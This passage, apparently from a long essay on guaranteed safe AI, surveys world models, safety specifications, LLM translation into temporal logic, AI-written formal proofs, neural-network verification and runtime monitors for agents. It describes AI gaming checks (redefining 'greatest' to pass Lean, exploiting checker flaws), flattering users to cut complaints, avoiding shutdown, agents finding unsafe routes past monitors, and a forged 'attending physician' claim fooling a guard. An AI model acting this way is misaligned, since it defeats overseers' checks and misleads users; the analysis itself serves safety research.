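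Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to simulate a system to prove things about it. A weight on an ideal spring obeys the equation

m × acceleration = −kx

where m is the weight's mass, x is its distance from the resting point and k is the stiffness of the spring. The total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, where v is the speed. If someone pulls the weight out 2 centimetres and lets go, it can never be more than 2 centimetres from the resting point, because the spring would then hold more energy than the system has. This holds for all time, and nobody has to compute where the weight is at any moment.

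The example counters Dickson's claim that guarantees can last only for short periods, at least for simple systems. It doesn't help much with viruses, because nobody knows of a similar quantity that would show a patient will stay healthy. Another reader doubted that anyone would find such a quantity for a complex neural network. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said that people should set limits on them and prove that the systems stay within those limits. He also stressed that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. This works well for locks, chips and warehouse robots, but not for the human body, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

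He gave bridges as another example. Engineers have reliable rules for building them, and an AI system could supply a proof that its design follows the rules. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule and collapses anyway, and a capable AI system with bad aims would be very good at that search.

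Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, is just as doubtful about biology. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that some proposals ask for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He suggested that anyone who disagrees try writing a world model and a safety specification for a biology lab that block dangerous results without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing pandemics. A model that treats every unfamiliar sequence as a possible weapon would fail because it would block Esvelt's research too.

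### A bet on a lock

*Provably Safe AI* suggests several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea because a lock is small and cheap and either opens or doesn't, but he offered to bet that nobody would manage it. One of the 2024 paper's authors, apparently Ben Goldhaber, accepted and put up $1,000 against his $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified lock design and made at least three working copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick one open. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

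Readers asked what counts as picking a lock. One described an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and cuts that adjust themselves. A proof that ignored such a device would be valid, but the device might still open the lock. Omohundro suggested a design that would defeat the device. The part that reads the key is physically separate from the part that checks it, so someone probing the keyhole learns nothing about the right key.

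At these stakes, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of success above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The man who took it has since said that his estimate fell below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

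## Writing the safety specification

A world model may predict that a warehouse robot will stop half a metre from a worker, but someone has to decide whether half a metre is acceptable. A safety specification records such decisions in a form that a verifier can check.

In words, the robot's specification might be: "The robot never moves while a worker is within 1 metre, and it delivers every package within ten minutes of picking it up." Engineers often write rules like this in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "at some moment, now or later". If d is the distance in metres to the nearest worker and v is the robot's speed, the rule becomes

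G(d < 1 → v = 0) ∧ G(picked up → F≤10 delivered)

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and F≤10 means "within ten minutes".

Such a formula is easy to get wrong. An engineer might start with G(d ≥ 1), which requires the robot to stay at least 1 metre from every worker, but no robot can guarantee that, because a worker can walk up to a parked one. If the formula had no second half, a robot that never moved would satisfy it. Removing only the ten-minute limit would let the robot take arbitrarily long to make its deliveries. Even the full formula permits a robot that never picks up a package.

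### How a specification differs from a reward

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, which scores what the system does. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per package and loses 100 per collision. A faster route that adds 150 deliveries and one collision a year gains 50 points, so the robot should take it to maximize its score. The robot also never finishes, because another package always adds a point.

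Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores like this from safety specifications. They want an AI system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it then has no reason to keep optimizing. A reward with a fixed maximum can still count as a specification. Specifications can also express conditions that rewards usually can't, including comparisons with what would otherwise have happened. Ammann's 2026 plan gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the AI doing nothing.

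A threshold relieves the pressure to keep optimizing only if it is easy to reach. A robot that needs a 99% chance of delivering on time can stop planning once it has a decent plan. If the engineers demand 99.9999999%, it may keep looking for small risks to remove, including the risk that someone switches it off. The specification also doesn't replace whatever the AI learned to pursue in training. If the robot learned to collect points, it will look for the plan that earns the most points among those that meet the threshold.

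### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would give if developers managed to write it.

| Level | Specification | In the warehouse | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody defines what is safe | None |
| 1 | The overall impressions of human judges | A panel watches the robot and votes | None |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A language model decides whether each plan obeys "don't endanger anyone" | The interpreter |
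| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few tractable properties | The robot never moves while any object is within 1 metre | None |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some concepts | The robot never moves near a worker, and a network decides what counts as a worker | The definitions of human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | An AI writes 400 rules about aisles, lifts and fire exits, and people approve each one | The author of the rules |
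| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | People write rules for every way the robot could hurt someone | None |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context | The rules also settle whether the warehouse should open on Sundays | Not stated |

The formula for the robot could belong to Level 3 or Level 4, depending on where d comes from. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest solid object. If the robot must ignore shelves and stop only for workers, a trained network will probably have to tell them apart. The proof then shows that the robot stops for anything the network classifies as a worker, which may not include a worker crouching under a tarpaulin.

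Guaranteed safe AI was supposed to let people trust a readable statement instead of an opaque network, but at Level 4 the statement itself contains an opaque network. This is still an improvement on an end-to-end system, since the network has one stated job and engineers can test how well it does that job. But no test set will include every odd posture and costume, and an AI system that searches hard for plans that meet the specification may find situations where the network is wrong.

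### From equivalent programs to harmful advice

Some specifications need no human concepts at all. One of the examples in the 2024 paper is an AI that translates software from the programming language C into Rust. The main requirement is that for every permitted input x,

old program(x) = new program(x)

The engineers add a list of security flaws that the new program must not have. Their world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. This works because the old program already defines the right answer, though the new one must copy its mistakes. If an old payroll program underpays everyone by a penny, its replacement must do the same. Dalrymple and colleagues add that equivalence becomes harder to define when the two programs have very different structures.

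Collision avoidance is also fairly tractable, because distance and speed are physical quantities. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests a "rulebook" in which some rules outrank others, so a car could cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child. A smaller core specification would still apply when the car left the conditions its designers had modelled.

A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify. Engineers could write G(¬harmful(answer)), where ¬ means "not", but they would still have to define "harmful". If they define it by its effects, they need a very detailed world model. For example, ibuprofen is reasonable for most people with a headache but dangerous for someone with a bleeding ulcer, and the chatbot may not know who is asking. The engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful. They would then need a reliable way to extract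 beliefs from a black box, and a chatbot that believed drinking bleach was good for people could recommend it without violating the specification.

Even perfect knowledge of a system's effects wouldn't settle every case. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 patients to have an operation. Without the operation, 10% of them would die. With it, 2% die, and a patient's chance of dying in surgery doesn't depend on whether they would have died without it. The advice reduces deaths from 100 to 20, but about 18 of those 20 people would have lived if they had refused the operation. A specification that compares death rates would accept the advice, while one that forbids causing any death that inaction would have avoided would reject it. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but choosing a definition means choosing an answer to cases like this, on which reasonable people disagree.

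### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Engineers who can't define harm may measure something that usually accompanies it, such as complaints per 1,000 conversations. Among ordinary chatbots, those with fewer complaints probably do less harm. But an AI system that searches for ways to reduce complaints may learn to flatter its users, or to give bad advice whose effects take years to appear. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a system with strong planning abilities may have to be highly accurate.

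Setting a threshold for complaints reduces a chatbot's incentive to flatter users but doesn't remove it. If the specification allows two complaints per 1,000 conversations, the chatbot gains nothing by going lower. But if honest advice draws three, the chatbot still has to flatter some users to pass.

Another option is a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A robot that works alone inside a locked fence can't run into anyone, although many robots outside fences are also safe. For more general systems, researchers have considered requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world or find out about it. Such an AI would be of little use for running a hospital. Engineers would also have to define "incentive", which may be no easier than defining "harm".

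The engineers could also try to learn the specification from data. In reward learning, an algorithm observes what people choose and infers a reward function that would explain their choices. Often several functions explain the same choices, however much data there is. If human drivers always avoid a corner of the warehouse that has both forklifts and a rough floor, more recordings won't reveal which one worries them. If it's the forklifts but the robot infers that it's the floor, the robot could start driving among the forklifts once someone repairs the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues add that many of these algorithms are very sensitive to their assumptions about how people choose, and that the learned reward is usually not interpretable. A proof that an AI respects it would therefore rely on another opaque network.

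A system-level specification avoids the need for some definitions. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a car's vision network always recognises one. Engineers can still specify that the whole car never hits anything. If the network mistakes a bin for a child and the car brakes, the car has met the specification. The verifier still has to account for the network's errors, but doesn't need a formal definition of correct vision. This works because a collision is easy to define at the system level, whereas "harm" from the chatbot is just as hard to define at that level.

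### Translating plain language into logic

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried having language models translate English into it. A translation can break its grammar, which a computer detects immediately. It can also be grammatical but mean the wrong thing, which a computer can't detect without something correct to compare it with.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of error. It tested language models on translating descriptions of simple planning puzzles, such as turning stacks of blocks upside down, into PDDL, a language for giving planning software a starting situation and a goal. Many different PDDL files can describe the same puzzle, so *Planetarium* converted each file into a graph and checked whether it was equivalent to the graph of the correct answer. Of the files OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were grammatical,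 94.4% described a puzzle that could be solved, and only 24.8% described the right puzzle. So in roughly 70% of cases, planning software could have found a working plan for the wrong puzzle. The best model with extra training on the task got 34.2% right.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, also gives these as its main figures on meaning. It reports that leading models write grammatical temporal logic over 90% of the time but often miss the intended meaning, and calls specification the bottleneck for verifying AI agents. A verifier with the wrong specification may find no violation in a dangerous plan, which gives people false assurance.

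The survey rates the certainty of the 24.8% to 34.2% range as "Very Low" because it comes from a single benchmark in a narrow domain. The benchmark may also understate the models' ability. Two of its three kinds of puzzle don't assign types to objects, but the models kept adding types, probably because their training data included other versions of the puzzles. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

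Later results depend heavily on the task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. Every model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best translated 96%. The researchers had refined their prompt through repeated trials, and the goals all came from one specialised setting. Ambiguous wording caused some of the failures.

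*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports much worse results for linear temporal logic, the kind with G and F. Even after seeing five examples, GPT-4o wrote grammatical formulas 78.2% of the time and correct ones only 14.7%. It often used names that weren't in the list it had to work from, as if the robot's formula mentioned "package sent" when the system recorded only "delivered". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% on a logic that describes what agents can bring about. Only 21.3% of its translations matched the reference answers exactly. The others counted as correct were judged equivalent by another language model, so the 69.4% is only as reliable as that judge.

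Some kinds of English are also harder for models to translate into formal language. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that models had more trouble with natural descriptions than with ones written from a template. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), requirements are harder to translate when they involve permissions, people with different roles or unstated constraints. Safety rules often contain these. For example, "Only a supervisor may restart the robot, except in a fire" contains a permission and a role, and leaves out who decides whether there is a fire. Asking a model for several translations makes it more likely that one is right, but an expert then has to pick it out.

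### Checking that the specification is the intended one

The English may itself be unclear. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without the number that appeared twice. A formal specification would state which result is correct, but only the user knows which result they want. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent formalization" for turning informal wishes into checkable statements, which can range from a few tests to a full logical specification.

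Lahiri suggests testing a specification before anyone writes the program. The specification should accept correct outputs, which he calls soundness, and reject altered ones, which he calls completeness. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

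Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. The correct result is 2, 3, and the specification accepts it. Now try four wrong results:

- 2, 3, 5 fails because 5 is not in both lists.
- 2, 2, 3 fails because 2 appears twice.
- 2 alone passes, although 3 is missing.
- The empty list passes, because it contains nothing that could break either rule.

The specification rejects two of the four, so its completeness on this test is 50%. To fix it, the programmer has to require an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. The automated checks that exposed this flaw also found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

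Users can also help specify a program without reading formal logic. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the correct output. In a small study using short benchmark problems, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. Lahiri acknowledges that real software is much harder to specify because it has changing state and many dependencies.

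Something similar could work for safety specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. If one version protects "workers" and another protects "people", the system could ask the warehouse manager whether the specification should cover a child on a school visit. The manager can answer immediately. This method is harder to use when the user doesn't know the answer either. A grid operator may want a verifier because she can't tell which switching sequences would cause a blackout.

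The people affected may also disagree about how much risk to accept. The warehouse owner might accept a higher risk of collision than someone who shares an aisle with the robot. Ammann's programme has sought research on how such groups could deliberate about acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences.

### Whether people can read the result

Formal specifications are meant to be the part that people can inspect. In *STL*, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors. They then showed 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, a simple game of capture the flag and a temporal-logic specification, and asked them to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win.

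On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve whatever they saw, so they did well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed a loss. A reviewer who makes that mistake with a safety specification will approve a dangerous system. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

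These specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols. A specification for a whole warehouse might have thousands of clauses, most of them written by an AI. If it had 1,000 clauses and the AI got 96% right, as the best model did with the game testers' goals, 40 would be wrong. Reviewers who caught nine out of ten mistakes would still miss four. The verifier can't catch the rest, because it takes the specification as given. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand temporal logic, points out that this also happens when people write the specification, since the tool applies a property even if the user has misunderstood it.

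A long specification written by an AI is therefore inspectable only in a weak sense. Anyone can read any clause, and software can search for contradictions and strange cases, but people who have read the whole document may still not know what it permits. Training might help, since participants in the 2023 study had only a short introduction to the notation.

Designers could also reduce how much people have to understand, as in the rulebook for cars. People would write a short core of rules against the worst outcomes, and a simple backup controller would enforce it. An AI could write the longer specification for everything else, where mistakes would mostly waste time and money. For a warehouse robot, the core might be a speed limit and a rule about stopping. For a chatbot, it is much less clear what the core would contain.

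## Proving that a system meets its specification

Once a world model and a specification exist, someone has to prove that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows. This used to look like the most expensive part of guaranteed safe AI, because few people can write formal proofs and the work is slow. By 2026, AI systems could do much of this work cheaply, at least for small programs.

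People can use an AI to find proofs without trusting it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of attempts, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 work with one multiplication, regardless of who or what proposed them.

Formal proofs work the same way. Each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker checks every line. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people have to understand the checker but not the proof or the system. Some negative results can also be certified. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that when a solver finds that a set of logical constraints has no solution, it can supply evidence for an independent program to check.

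An AI can also keep trying until it succeeds. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models an AI that must get a program through four stages, from writing the code to satisfying a solver. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and all four take 4/δ, or 20 attempts when δ is 0.2. The paper's simulated runs, more than 90,000 in total, all succeeded, but the model assumes δ is never zero.

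If a program breaks its specification, there is no valid proof that it meets it, and an AI can get a proof accepted only by exploiting a flaw in the checker. Suppose a checker accepts one bad proof in 10,000. An AI that submits 10,000 different bad proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The checker therefore has to be simple enough for people to be almost certain that it is correct.

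### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use "verifier" broadly enough to include ordinary testing. They rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs whatever tests the developers think of |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates with random details |
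| 4 | Uses the system's answers to choose inputs more likely to make it fail |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to choose inputs |
| 6 | Samples inputs in a way that would cover all of them, given unlimited time |
| 7 | Does the same, but starts where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
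| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only Levels 8, 9 and 10 count as strong guarantees. For a formal proof, Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient, because people can rely on the small checker instead of reading the proof.

Level 8 may give less assurance than it seems to. Suppose a verifier has covered 99.9% of the states a warehouse robot could be in and has found no collision. The remaining 0.1% might include states in a corridor the robot uses every hour. To turn coverage into a probability of failure, engineers also need to know how often the robot will be in the states the verifier hasn't covered.

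In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that obtaining strong guarantees for even fairly simple properties of software was very burdensome because the work was highly specialised. They hoped to automate it with an AI trained only on mathematics and computer science and able to interact only with a theorem prover. Such an AI would know little about the outside world and have no way to affect it. But the recent successes have come mostly from general-purpose models, so developers have to restrict what the model can access while it works.

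### The standard set by hand

The operating-system core seL4 shows how much work a strong guarantee took before AI could help. It isolates programs from one another so that a fault in one can't spread to another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code did what its formal specification required. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools and libraries. That is about 435 lines of C code verified per person-year. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly.

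DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested software of this kind against attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. Researchers rebuilt the software of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter, using seL4 and other verified components. In 2015 a team of hackers had six weeks to take control of it. They started with access to one part of its computer system but couldn't reach the rest.

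In HACMS, a verified core kept unverified programs away from the helicopter's flight controls. Much of the software on board had no proof, and HACMS didn't prove that the helicopter would fly safely. Designers could contain a learned component in the same way, by proving what the software around it allows it to reach. That would limit the component's access but wouldn't make it easier to understand.

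### Programs that an AI wrote

A proof may be about a neural network, a physical system that a network controls, or ordinary code that an AI wrote. Ordinary code is the easiest to verify, because programming languages have exact rules and the AI can rewrite a program to simplify its proof.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications to test this. "Vericoding" means having an AI write both a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. In one task, the program has to add two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s, and

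number(result) = number(first list) + number(second list)

The AI has to prove this for lists of any length. Most tasks in the benchmark need just one function, and a typical solution takes fewer than 100 lines. Models usually had five attempts and received the error messages from each failure.

The tasks use Dafny, Verus (which checks Rust programs) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver handles most of the proof, and the programmer adds hints where it gets stuck. Verus is harder than Dafny, partly because it has to account for the limited size of numbers in a real computer. Lean, which is popular with mathematicians, requires a more explicit proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks it.

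*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) introduced 1,006 harder problems from programming competitions. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported proofs for the whole benchmark. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whole software projects, where the parts depend on each other. The table compares these with results, including the latest from *AxDafny* (2026), on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs.

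| Benchmark | Language | The AI receives | The AI writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 2024 | Dafny | Specification and code | Proof hints | 68% |
| DafnyBench, 2025 | Dafny | Specification and code | Proof hints | 89% |
| DafnyBench, 2026 | Dafny | Specification and code | Proof hints | 92.7% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Dafny | Specification | Code and proof | 67.5% for the best model; 82.2% for nine models together |
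| Vericoding, 2025 | Verus | Specification | Code and proof | 30.9% for the best model; 44.3% together |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Lean | Specification | Code and proof | 17.9% for the best model; 26.8% together |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | Verus | Specification and code | Proof | 13.8% on the first attempt |
| VeriContest, October 2026 | Lean | Specification and code | Proof | 100%, with up to 40 official checks |
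| Vero, August 2026 | Lean | Interfaces and specifications for a project | Code and proof | 27 of 43 projects |

The jump on VeriContest is partly due to the rules. Xie and colleagues gave each model one attempt, while Serbanuta and colleagues let Claude Opus 5.5 revise its proofs after seeing Lean's errors. For a fairer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran the Verus test with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. The model proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. That suggests that a better model also contributed to the jump, though the published proofs had been online since May and Opus 5.5 might have seen them in training. No Lean proofs of the same theorems had existed before.

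The Lean run covered 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median time of 3.4 minutes per theorem. Small models have caught up quickly. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the sample theorems it tried, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort or above.

Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that built the verifier, so an independent repetition would be useful. Their proofs are about Lean translations of the programs and specifications. They tested the translated code on 19,555 cases from 105 problems and found no disagreement with the original. Tests covered the specifications for 658 of the 1,007 problems, and AI reviewers examined many of the others. In two groups the reviewers checked only a sample, which seems to have left 138 specifications without an individual check. An error in one of those could have made its theorem easier to prove.

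Whole projects remain harder to verify. *Vero* contains 43 projects with 2,705 specifications. On ten of them, every AI system that Ye and colleagues tried failed, even when it received working code and only had to write the proofs. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of shared results, as human experts do. When they changed the code in one file to simplify a proof, they sometimes broke proofs in another.

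### What an accepted proof can leave out

A verifier's approval may mean very little if the program gives it almost nothing to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which an AI writes Dafny code that a tool then turns into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on their results, and only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a definition in the separate specification.

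Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its only stated condition is that the result is at least 0. Dafny would correctly prove that a program that always returns 0 meets this condition, although the right answer for 5, 3, 7 is 7. The 1.9% figure probably exaggerates the problem a little, since a program can state a useful condition without referring to an outside definition, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge.

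An AI can also change what a claim means without changing its wording. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of a theorem about the greatest member of a set. An element is the greatest if it belongs to the set and no other member is larger. If the AI redefines "greatest" to require only that the element belong to the set, it can prove that 3 is the greatest of 3, 5 and 7, and Lean accepts the proof.

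Lwin's system therefore compares the theorem with the original, blocks new definitions that would change its meaning, and lists every assumption behind the proof. These checks matter even when nobody has cheated. On 100 tasks from real software projects, several AI systems scored 100 under the benchmark's own rules but only 88 to 96 when Lwin excluded proofs with non-standard assumptions. Some of the projects' existing results relied on unproved steps, so new proofs that used those results relied on them too.

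A correct program can also fail in ways the specification doesn't cover. *AxDafny* verified 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers converted those 52 programs to Python and ran the usual competition tests, 44 were too slow, two used too much memory, and only six passed. The specifications defined the right answers but set no time limit.

AI progress has thus made it much easier to find proofs, which was a serious obstacle when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024. It has done less to ensure that the specification and the world model are right.

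### Proofs about a neural network

A network has no loops or named variables for a proof to refer to, so verifiers usually calculate which outputs it can produce. In bound propagation, a verifier starts with limits on the inputs and works out limits on each neuron in turn until it reaches the output. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, which Soares used in 2018 to illustrate the kind of transparency MIRI wanted.

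Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that replace negative numbers with 0:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = a + b

Each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates that the output is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose, because a and b are never positive together and the output can't exceed 1. If the specification allows an output of at most 1.5, the verifier can't yet prove that the network meets it.

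The verifier can solve this by splitting the inputs. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and the output is also at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the specification. Better methods need fewer splits because they track how neurons depend on each other. But each neuron may be either zero or positive, so in the worst case 300 neurons require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

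An experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. One was that a network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. A pilot can understand this property, and engineers can state it using only the network's inputs and outputs.

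Verifiers have since handled much larger networks, but usually to check narrower properties. An annual competition for network verifiers began in 2020. Its 2022 tasks included VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters. The verifiers had to determine whether small changes to a photograph could alter the network's answer. Some tasks allowed changes to one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. In 2023 the competition also included small transformers, the type of network used in language models.

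A proof of this kind applies only to slightly altered versions of one photograph, so it doesn't show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in the next one. For a language model, the proof might have to show that nothing a person could type would produce a harmful answer. Verifiers can't handle so many inputs on such large networks, and they would also need a definition of "harmful". Developers keep building larger networks, which makes verification harder.

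### Proofs about a machine under neural control

When a neural network controls a machine, engineers can often prove what the machine will do without explaining how the network works. They look for a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the machine. From how this number changes as the machine runs, they can prove that the machine is safe or will reach its target.

A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at its target. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In the chemical tank, any deviation x from the target temperature halves each hour when the heater and cooler are off. The function V(x) = x² therefore falls to a quarter of its value every hour, so the tank approaches its target temperature.

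A barrier function shows that a system never enters an unsafe state. It is zero or less wherever the system may start and positive in every unsafe state, and it can't go from zero or less to positive in a single step. The original proof about the tank amounts to using the barrier function B(x) = |x| − 2. B starts at zero or less and never becomes positive, because the network can't push the deviation past 2 degrees.

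A supermartingale does a similar job when chance is involved. Its average value after the next step is never higher than its present value. Suppose a warehouse shelf has one package on it, and each minute the number n goes up or down by one with equal probability. The process stops if the shelf is empty, and the shelf collapses if n reaches 100. Let S = n/100. Its average after one step is

½ × (n + 1)/100 + ½ × (n − 1)/100 = n/100

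so on average S doesn't rise. S is never negative and equals 1 at the collapse. A standard theorem then says that the probability of ever reaching the collapse is at most the starting value of S, which is 1%. The result covers unlimited time, and nobody has to simulate the shelf.

A suitable function is hard to guess for a complicated machine, so researchers train another neural network to be the certificate. The training program samples states of the machine and adjusts the network wherever the network breaks the required conditions. A verifier then searches all the states for a violation. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and the process repeats. The finished certificate may be as hard to read as the controller, but people only have to trust the verifier.

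In 2024 Mirco Giacobbe, Daniel Kroening and colleagues applied this idea to computer chips, in a method called neural model checking. A chip might be required to answer every request eventually. The researchers trained networks on random runs of a chip's design to produce a number that falls while a request is waiting. The number can't fall forever, so the chip must answer. A solver checked that the number falls as required in every state of the design, including states that the random runs missed. On a set of standard hardware designs, the method outperformed leading academic and commercial tools.

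Chips suit this method because engineers know exactly how their designs behave. For physical machines, researchers have mostly worked on simple simulated systems with only a few variables, such as a pendulum. If a verifier divides the range of each variable into 100 intervals, three variables give a million combinations and ten give 10²⁰. A certificate for a physical machine also holds only as far as the equations describe it correctly, as the tank with better insulation showed.

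### Checking what an agent is about to do

Nobody can prove much about a whole language model, so researchers have tried to verify a program that approves or blocks its actions. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts with a safety rule in plain English, such as who may read which hospital records. A language model turns the rule into a short Python program and a set of formal conditions. It can ask the user about anything ambiguous, or choose the most plausible reading if nobody is available. It then tests the program, and a verifier either proves that the program meets the conditions or returns an error for the model to correct.

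While the agent runs, the approved program checks each action before it takes effect, which is much faster than writing a new proof each time. Miculicich and colleagues tested the system on attacks against agents, access to hospital databases and restricted web tasks, and concluded that it substantially improves the trustworthiness of agents.

The proof covers only the Python program. At each step another language model reads the agent's data and fills in the program's inputs, such as the user's role. If someone falsely writes "I am the attending physician" in a message and the model enters that role, the program will apply the rule for physicians to the wrong person, even though it is working as proved. A hospital could avoid this by taking the role from its login system, which the agent can't change. Designers need to supply the most important facts through ordinary code wherever possible,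 because the proof doesn't guarantee that the inputs are correct.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily lead to good results. In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, the safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

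Suppose an airline doesn't allow changes to cheap tickets. An agent tries to change one, and the monitor blocks it. The agent then cancels the ticket and books another, which breaks the refund rules. Even if the monitor blocks that too, the customer still has no answer. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe action gets through. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts in a task and the monitor independently stops each with probability 94%, it stops all ten only about 54% of the time.

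The 5% figure comes from a single study and may not apply to newer agents or other tasks, but it shows why developers should count the tasks an agent completes safely as well as the actions a monitor blocks. *VeriGuard* includes one possible remedy, telling the agent which rule it broke and asking for a new plan. This could help an honest agent that misunderstood the rule, but it would also show an agent with bad aims what to avoid next time. Dantas and colleagues list enforcing safety over whole plans, rather than single actions, among the most important open problems. For the airline, that would mean checking, before the agent cancels anything, that it has a permitted way to finish the job.

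## Bengio's Scientist AI: a predictor without goals as a guardrail

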